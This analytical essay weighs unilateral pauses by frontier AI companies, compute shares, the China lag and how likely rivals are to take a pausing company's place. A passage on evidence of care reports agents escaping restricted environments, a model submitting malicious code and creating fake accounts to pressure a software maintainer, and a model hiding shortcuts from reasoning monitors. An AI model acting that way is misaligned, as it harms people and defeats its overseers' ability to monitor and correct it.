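Alexander argues that if the careful companies left the race, it would go on without them and worse companies would win. He defends this premise mainly by analogy. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length from Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which he says that he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to do it while its enemies kept theirs. He also wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender on the grounds that war is evil.

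The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees with him. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), Decker argues that safety work takes money and time, so a company can do it only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

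Whether Decker is right depends on how close together the remaining companies would be. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, the leader's exit made a disaster more likely when the next two teams were close, but less likely when they were far apart.

Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. He gives this as a reason not to stop, but it also makes a short pause less risky. If the danger is at least three years away, a careful company that lost a few months of its lead would have time to regain them.

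### Whether the argument works for everyone

Buterin objects that anyone could make the same argument. A company that openly wants to dominate the world and one that wants to save it would both conclude they must build powerful AI first. Alexander himself once distinguished asymmetric weapons from symmetric ones. Asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right, while symmetric ones, such as violence, work equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks Plan C is a symmetric weapon. It also requires each company to be right about which side is good, and he thinks both sides of an ordinary conflict may have valid grounds to believe they are right.

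On this view, whether rivals would replace a company that stops isn't fixed, because they race partly for the same reason Alexander gives for racing them. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fall into the same trap. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence, relies on moral principles and historical comparisons and doesn't estimate how rivals would behave if one company stopped. He also has more sympathy than Alexander for developers in China and elsewhere that publish their models, so he may see less difference in care between the company that stops and its rivals.

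Alexander could answer, as Glover did, that a fair description of the choice has to include that others will carry on. Alexander says he wants everyone to bargain for a pause first, but if the bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should "unilaterally surrender". Buterin's objection is stronger if the race is still young enough for one company's restraint to change what others do. Glover warned that people usually can't tell when they are in such a spiral.

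Ben Pace thinks Alexander chose the wrong analogies. In one of his own, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A second group arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another analogy, a safety company starts to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one.

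The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A victory for the Democrats or Ukraine would not endanger everyone, but Pace believes a careful company's superintelligence might. If both companies would probably cause the same catastrophe, they differ little in care and there is little reason to help either. Alexander's supporters could reply that Pace's Mexican government can arrest both groups, whereas a company deciding whether to pause can't stop anyone else. An employee who leaves the maker of the doomsday device has even less power, and Pace doesn't say what happens to the device afterwards.

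Mowshowitz agrees that a worldwide pause is the best plan and that the world as a whole should prepare for its failure, but he doesn't think it follows that any particular person should stay at an AI company. Leading developers use up time by advancing AI, and he thinks people who quit and raise the alarm do help the campaign for a pause. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C, although he isn't sure and accepts that extreme versions could harm it.

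Mowshowitz argues that some of a careful company's work brings the danger closer for everybody, because others would not have done it as soon. His claim is plausible for the company that sets the pace but less so for one that is keeping up. Alexander's best answer is that losing the careful companies' staff and influence would be permanent, while the publicity from a resignation fades, as it did after OpenAI's military contract.

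### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a stronger form, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The company moves the affected staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause.

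The company also defines the pause itself, in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It can offer to adapt the definition later so that others can join.

Irving's premise is that rivals' behaviour is uncertain and that a company can find out about it at a limited cost. He doesn't have to show that they would follow. A simple calculation shows why a temporary pause has a lower bar to clear than a permanent stop. Let:

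- p be the chance of a worldwide pause if the company carries on
- d be how much the company's own pause raises that chance
- A be the chance that AI turns out well after a worldwide pause
- C be the chance that it turns out well without one, if the company never paused
- C′ be the same chance if the company did pause and others didn't follow.

If the company carries on, the chance of a good outcome is pA + (1 − p)C. If it pauses, the chance is (p + d)A + (1 − p − d)C′. Pausing is better when

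d > (1 − p)(C − C′)/(A − C′).

Suppose that if a company keeps going, the chance of a worldwide pause is 10% (p), and the chance of a good outcome is 90% with a worldwide pause (A) and 60% without one (C). If stopping permanently would cut the 60% to 50%, it is worthwhile only if it makes a worldwide pause at least 22.5 percentage points more likely. If pausing temporarily would cut the 60% only to 58%, because the company keeps its staff and most of its lead, an increase of 5.6 points is enough.

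These numbers are invented, but they help show what the disagreement is about. If Alexander is right that stopping makes a worldwide pause less likely, d is negative and no pause of this kind is worthwhile. If Mowshowitz is right that stopping may help even when others continue, C′ is higher than C and a pause is worthwhile even if nobody follows. Irving mainly wants to keep C′ close to C.

Keeping C′ close to C may be hard. Some of the people a company moves to alignment research joined the company to build more capable models, and they could leave to do that elsewhere, as two Google engineers did when they founded Character.AI. The company would also have to notice in time that the pause had failed. If it waits a year because its rivals keep hinting that they may join, it could lose much more of its lead than it planned.

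Alexander would prefer the companies that take the danger seriously to agree among themselves to pause. Irving denies that such a deal is simply easier to get than a company's decision to pause alone. A conditional promise commits managers to act later on ambiguous evidence about what competitors are doing and why, and companies don't usually make decisions that way. If OpenAI or Anthropic had promised to pause for as long as the other did, its managers would have had to decide whether the other's short or partial pauses in 2026 counted.

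### A pause as a signal to China

Lifland wants a pause to extend beyond American companies. He and his colleagues argue for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In their view, development should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and it should then proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China.

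Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small", and hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland thinks safety would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter. If so, China could eventually replace whatever work the United States gave up, and a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Alexander's Plan A includes the kind of deal Lifland wants, so the two agree about the best outcome but differ over whether somebody should pause first to get it.

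Lifland's evidence is mostly forecasts of how long each measure would delay AI. He gives no comparable estimate of how China's leaders would react to a pause. Amodei would also seek an agreement with China, but he would keep restricting its access to advanced chips and wouldn't pause first. He welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Those steps suggest that the two governments can agree on something without a pause.

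The history of biological weapons is a reason to be cautious about using a pause as a signal. Many Soviet officials didn't believe Nixon's renunciation, and others may have seen it as a chance to get ahead. The United States would give up far more by pausing AI than it did by renouncing those weapons, so a pause should be more convincing, but a rival seeking an advantage would also gain more by carrying on. Lifland's plan addresses this by allowing the United States to resume. But China's leaders could keep talks going for months while their own developers caught up, and American officials would have to judge whether the Chinese were negotiating or stalling.

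A single company can send only a weak version of this signal. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI, Google and xAI didn't, China's leaders would learn something about Anthropic but little about American policy. They might pay more attention if the pause led the American government to restrict the other companies.

### Whether rivals could believe it and check it

A company that pauses conditionally threatens to resume if others don't join and promises to stay paused if they do. Because a company in a race wants to resume anyway, rivals will easily believe the threat but have more reason to doubt the promise.

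People were arguing about pausing alone well before 2026. David Manheim wrote that a unilateral halt by one company or country "is not credible without assurances". Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, replied that "not credible" sounded too strong, and that small movements in the right direction were still worthwhile. They may both be right, since a halt can do some good even if few people believe it will last, but a halt meant to get others to halt too depends on their believing it.

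When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed (The Conversation, *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, 2026). The head of Google DeepMind also agreed, all within a day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already opposed the idea (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). The three leaders gave up nothing by agreeing, however, and Martin thought their companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely (*Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). Olson writes that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it (*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, 2026).

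A company can make its promise more believable by giving up something valuable, but then it loses more if nobody follows. Anthropic has given up little in the steps it has taken alone, so its rivals can't learn much from them.

Amodei's main answer is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. A team with access like an employee's could see whether a large training run was under way and report if the company broke its commitment. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals hold back together only if each can quickly see what the other is doing, which suggests why this monitoring matters.

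Evaluators inside Anthropic can't see what OpenAI or a Chinese company is doing. A conditional pause requires evaluators in every company whose behaviour it depends on, which is why Amodei wants governments to require them. They also need to stay long enough to check that a company has fixed the weaknesses they find, which METR and Redwood Research had not done at OpenAI. Small experiments are harder to spot than large training runs, and researchers can run the same experiment to improve safety or capabilities, a problem similar to one that inspectors of biological laboratories faced.

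If each company defines its own pause, as Irving suggests, a pause is easier to start but harder for others to check. A rival that has stopped only its largest training runs may say it has paused, while a company that has also stopped small experiments may disagree. A company could avoid this dispute by publishing its conditions before it pauses. It might say that it will stop all training runs above a certain size for 90 days, then resume unless evaluators have confirmed that three named rivals have done the same. Its managers would then have much clearer evidence to interpret.

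However, a public offer to named competitors might attract antitrust lawyers' attention, and a lawsuit already accuses four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. Anthropic's conditional promises contain no dates, named rivals or outside judges. The company says it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply, and will have to use its best judgement.

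## How far replacement can be estimated for frontier AI

In the 2026 debate about pausing, people disagreed over what rivals would do if one company stopped, but they rarely gave numerical estimates. Outsiders can estimate some of the quantities needed: how much computing power each developer has, how far apart the best models are, and how easily chips move between companies. They know far less about how careful each developer is, and no frontier developer has yet stopped for long enough to show how the others would react.

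### Who has the computing power

Developers need compute both to build models and to run them for customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The last column gives each developer's share of the combined total, about 6.1 million.

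| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 10% |

The ranges are wide because developers publish little about their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the estimate for OpenAI starts from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, and the estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI described Anthropic to investors. The figure for Google DeepMind depends on a guess about how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. Any of the top three developers could therefore have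 a quarter of frontier compute.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take three months to install. The five developers used about 38% of this capacity. The rest probably went to smaller developers, systems that choose posts and advertisements, and models for images, biology or robotics. Some of it could move to frontier work if a leading developer left.

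Few of the world's AI chips are in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. That would put the total at about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. The Chinese company Huawei makes its own AI chips, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

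### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI also combines test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within a third of a point of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a third of a point is about a week's progress. But the margin of error on either score is several points, which is several months of progress.

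Chinese developers are further back. From 2023 to the end of 2025, their best models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. US government testers put DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about eight months behind, The Decoder reported in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. An American model had first passed its score on the index six months earlier, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

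Not everyone accepts a lag of that size. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, only two American models ranked above it in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Estimates of the lag depend on which tests are used, and sometimes on how a gap in scores is converted into time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It also gives the average gap as 8 points, which is nearly seven months at 14 points of progress a year.

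Abu Baker argues from China's lag that American companies could pause for a month without losing their lead. That follows if the lag is six months but not if it is two weeks. China could also need longer than the lag to replace American work, because a follower can copy methods that a leader has shown to work. Without a leader to copy, a developer six months behind might take much longer than six months to reach a point nobody has reached before.

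### The price of leading and of following

OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2025 about half of its compute went to research and training and half to serving customers. Epoch AI found that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other work before the final training run of a model. Anyone who wanted to replace a leading developer would have to pay for such experiments as well as the final run.

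Matching an existing model costs much less than advancing the frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about as well on the index as Grok 4, which xAI had released nine months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of which it labels speculative, DeepSeek used about a fiftieth as much computing in training. A Chinese company can therefore reproduce an earlier American capability on a modest budget, but this doesn't show that it could afford to push the frontier forward. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which limits how much they could spend if the American companies stopped.

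### The November chip rule

Chinese developers have made up for some of their chip shortage by renting chips abroad. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that US export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use data centres outside China. A new US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

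The rule probably slows the Chinese developers who might replace an American one. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips. The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips that an American developer gives up, so American rivals are more likely to get them.

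These are forecasts, because the rule is only weeks old. Officials may grant licences, and Chinese buyers have found ways around earlier controls. Epoch AI found that trade records were consistent with $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. But the rule is based on an idea already present in American export-control law, that a government can lower a replacement rate.

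### Why concentration cuts both ways

At first, a developer in such a concentrated industry seems hard to replace. Few companies can spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and even those that can may not be able to get the chips. In May 2026, the think tank CNAS described chip production as a binding constraint and said that more manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Even so, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But manufacturers were already struggling to meet demand, so one developer's exit would not make them produce much more.

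Because of the same shortage, someone else will want any chips that a departing developer gives up. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and rivals are already renting from one another. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 chips that SpaceX's own AI developer had been using. The rent for Colossus 1 and part of a second site was to be $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips for $920 million a month, starting in October.

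OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a developer withdrew, the interests of the companies that own its chips would matter as much as its own in determining how the chips were used. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through DeepMind. If Anthropic stopped renting them, Google could give the chips to DeepMind or rent them to OpenAI.

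A developer that wanted to keep its chips idle would have to keep paying for them. Epoch AI cites five years as a typical length for a cloud contract, and Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, keeping the chips idle for a year would cost about $24 billion. The developer would also have given up the business that paid for them, so its investors would press it to sublet them.

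Differences between the companies' chips would slow the transfer. About half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium chips, while OpenAI used mainly Nvidia's. A rival would have to adapt its software before it could make full use of chips from another manufacturer.

Staff can leave a company more quickly than chips can, as the engineers who founded Character.AI showed. Customers can also leave quickly and spend their money elsewhere. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it closed, much of that income would go to the companies that were already bidding for chips.

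### A worked estimate

Suppose that frontier developers use 100 units of compute, and that a developer with 25 of them stops. Its rivals have the other 75. Only the figure of a quarter comes from data. The other assumptions are guesses to show how the calculation works:

- One unit of compute does one unit of frontier work, whoever uses it.
- The developer had used all 25 units for frontier work.
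- Its former staff and customers allow rivals to do 3 more units of work, whatever happens to the chips.
- If it moves the chips to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, rivals use the published results to do 2 more units of frontier work.
- If it gives the chips up for resale, 80% go to frontier rivals and the rest to other uses.

If the chips stay idle, rivals replace 3 of the 25 lost units, so the replacement rate is 12%. If the chips move to alignment research, the rate is 5/25, or 20%. If the chips are resold, rivals gain 20 units from the chips and 3 from staff and customers, so the rate is 23/25, or 92%.

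The break-even rate is 91% if rivals' work is 10% more harmful and 50% if it is twice as harmful. Here is how much abstaining changes expected harm in each case:

| What happens to the chips | Replacement rate | Rivals 10% more harmful | Rivals twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay idle | 12% | 87% less | 76% less |
| They move to alignment research | 20% | 78% less | 60% less |
| Rivals and others take them | 92% | 1% more | 84% more |

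What happens to the abstainer's chips matters more here than how much less careful its rivals are. If the chips sit idle, abstaining increases harm only if rivals are more than eight times as harmful as the abstainer. If the chips are used for alignment research, rivals would have to be more than five times as harmful. If the chips are resold, abstaining increases harm even if rivals are only 9% more harmful.

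The conclusion in the resale case also depends on the 80% figure. If the remaining frontier developers got only about a third of the chips, matching their share of the world's other working chips, the replacement rate would fall to about 44%, and abstaining would reduce harm even if rivals were twice as harmful. A figure as high as 80% would require frontier developers to outbid almost everyone else. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world's total tripled, so frontier developers do tend to outbid other users, but nobody has measured by how much.

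The calculation also assumes that the industry does not grow. A developer that has 25 units of compute and was quadrupling its compute each year would have had 100 units after a year. Even if it leaves its old chips idle, manufacturers will still make the 75 units it no longer orders, and somebody else will buy them. If 80% of those go to frontier rivals, and staff and customers again replace 12% of the lost work, the replacement rate at the end of the year is 72%. Abstaining then reduces harm by 21% with the small care gap but increases it by 44% with the large one. To keep the rate at 12%, the developer would have to keep buying chips and leave those idle as well.

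A developer that pauses training but keeps selling its existing models, as Irving proposed, is less likely to be replaced than one that closes, because it keeps most of its customers and has income to pay for the chips it isn't using.

The length of the delay depends on whether developers build on one another's work or repeat it. Suppose progress depends on the total amount of frontier work. If the chips sit idle after the exit, 78 units remain, and a year's progress takes a little over 15 months. If the chips are resold, it takes about a year and a week. But if every developer is separately making much the same discoveries, the total hardly matters, and one developer's exit delays the frontier only if that developer was in the lead, usually by less than three months.

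### Evidence on who is more careful

The estimate uses care gaps of 10% and 100% because nobody has measured the actual gap. Government testers rated DeepSeek V4 Pro and its American rivals on a single scale of ability, but no such scale exists for care. The evidence on care is mostly incidents and what each company chose to publish about them.

Several leading developers had serious incidents in 2026. Agents escaped restricted environments at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards off. According to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

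Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that it had accidentally penalised a model for what the model wrote in its reasoning about taking shortcuts. The model then mentioned shortcuts less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An error like this makes a model harder to monitor without causing a visible accident.

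These incidents can't be used to rank developers. A developer that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the escapes it finds will seem more careless than one that doesn't look or doesn't publish. The result of the July test also depended partly on the institute's decision to leave internet access on. Anthropic reported how many test runs it had searched for escapes. Researchers would need similar counts from every developer, for tests of similar difficulty, to compare escape rates.

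Independent reviews, such as the one METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, avoid some of these problems. But to estimate a care gap, the same reviewers would have to examine each developer with the same access, and they would still have to judge how much each fault adds to the chance of a catastrophe.

The gap in care also depends on who the replacement would be. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all test their models for dangerous abilities and have all made mistakes, so the gap between any two of them could be small, and the rival could even be the more careful one. The gap is probably larger between any of them and a developer that publishes a model's weights, because that developer can't withdraw the model or add safeguards afterwards. In the resale case above, American rivals get most of the chips, so the small care gap may be the more accurate estimate. But this is a judgement about a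 few companies, and Anthropic's staff and critics would disagree about it.

### Why the usual methods fail

A developer with a quarter of frontier compute is too big for the supply-and-demand formula, and much of what it produces, such as unreleased research and models, has no market price.

Difference-in-differences and synthetic controls need comparison developers that the exit did not affect. Frontier AI has about five developers, all of which compete for staff and watch one another's announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent chips from some of the same cloud companies, so nobody can tell whether their slowdowns in 2026 were independent. A synthetic control would also be a weak test with only about four companies for comparison.

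Runner-up gaps are easier to measure but cover only models that outsiders can test. A developer may have a much stronger model in its laboratory or be holding one back out of caution, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A company that withholds its best model looks further behind than it is, so a rival that relied on the measured gap would underestimate how quickly that company could take the rival's place. Researchers could ask experts instead, but most would draw on the same few public estimates of compute, many of them from Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

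Rivals may also react for reasons unrelated to chips or staff. If the exit alarmed them into cutting their own frontier work by 10%, they would do 7.5 fewer units. The replacement rate would fall from 92% to 62% with resale, and it would be negative with idle chips because the rivals would do less work than before the exit. If they saw an opportunity and did 10% more, the rate would be 122% with resale and 42% with idle chips. In Gan's race model, even the direction of the response depends on the size of the prize, which nobody knows.

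AI is also changing the industry that researchers would be measuring. As models do more of the research, a developer needs fewer people and can turn compute into progress more directly. This makes the resale case more important, because chips matter more and departing staff matter less. A three-month lead may also grow if the leader's models speed up its research more than its rivals' models speed up theirs. Lags from 2023 to 2025 would then be a poor guide to lags in 2027.

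### Histories without safety-minded founders

Some people have tried to judge the effect of taking part by looking at how the race began. People worried about the dangers of AI inspired or founded several of today's leading AI companies, and critics blame them for starting the race. Testing this claim means imagining how AI would have developed without them.

In one such history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies still develop language models, but treat them as dull office software, and nobody talks about general intelligence. Models as large as GPT-4 arrive in 2026, three years later than they really did. By then computers are cheaper, so once the companies notice that larger models work better, they catch up within about two years. They reach dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time as in reality, and almost nobody has worked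 on safety.

On this account, others fully replace the founders' work but do it less carefully, and the founders brought the technology forward by a few years at first and by very little in the end. Another view is that a world without the founders would be only six months to a year behind the real one, because computers were improving anyway and many people wanted to build thinking machines. A third view is that both accounts wrongly treat technology as inevitable. Solar power, for example, was ready for development in the 1970s, but companies and governments neglected it for decades.

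Google had built LaMDA, a conversational model, by May 2021, so the invention did not depend on OpenAI. But Google kept LaMDA from the public, and investment surged after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nvidia's sales of AI chips rose more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI may therefore have been easy to replace as an inventor, but without it the investment boom might have come later.

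This evidence can't show what would have happened without the founders, because they also affected Google. It had bought DeepMind in 2014, competed with OpenAI for researchers and read the same warnings. Google's care over LaMDA might have been partly due to the founders.

The imagined history also changes more than who the founders are. In it, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several chip companies. That makes chips more plentiful later and helps the world catch up. Without that detail, the delay might have lasted. Anyone who writes such a history has to make dozens of choices like this, and a critic can reach the opposite conclusion by changing a few. Internal budgets from before November 2022 would at least show how much Google, Microsoft and Meta already planned to spend on language models.
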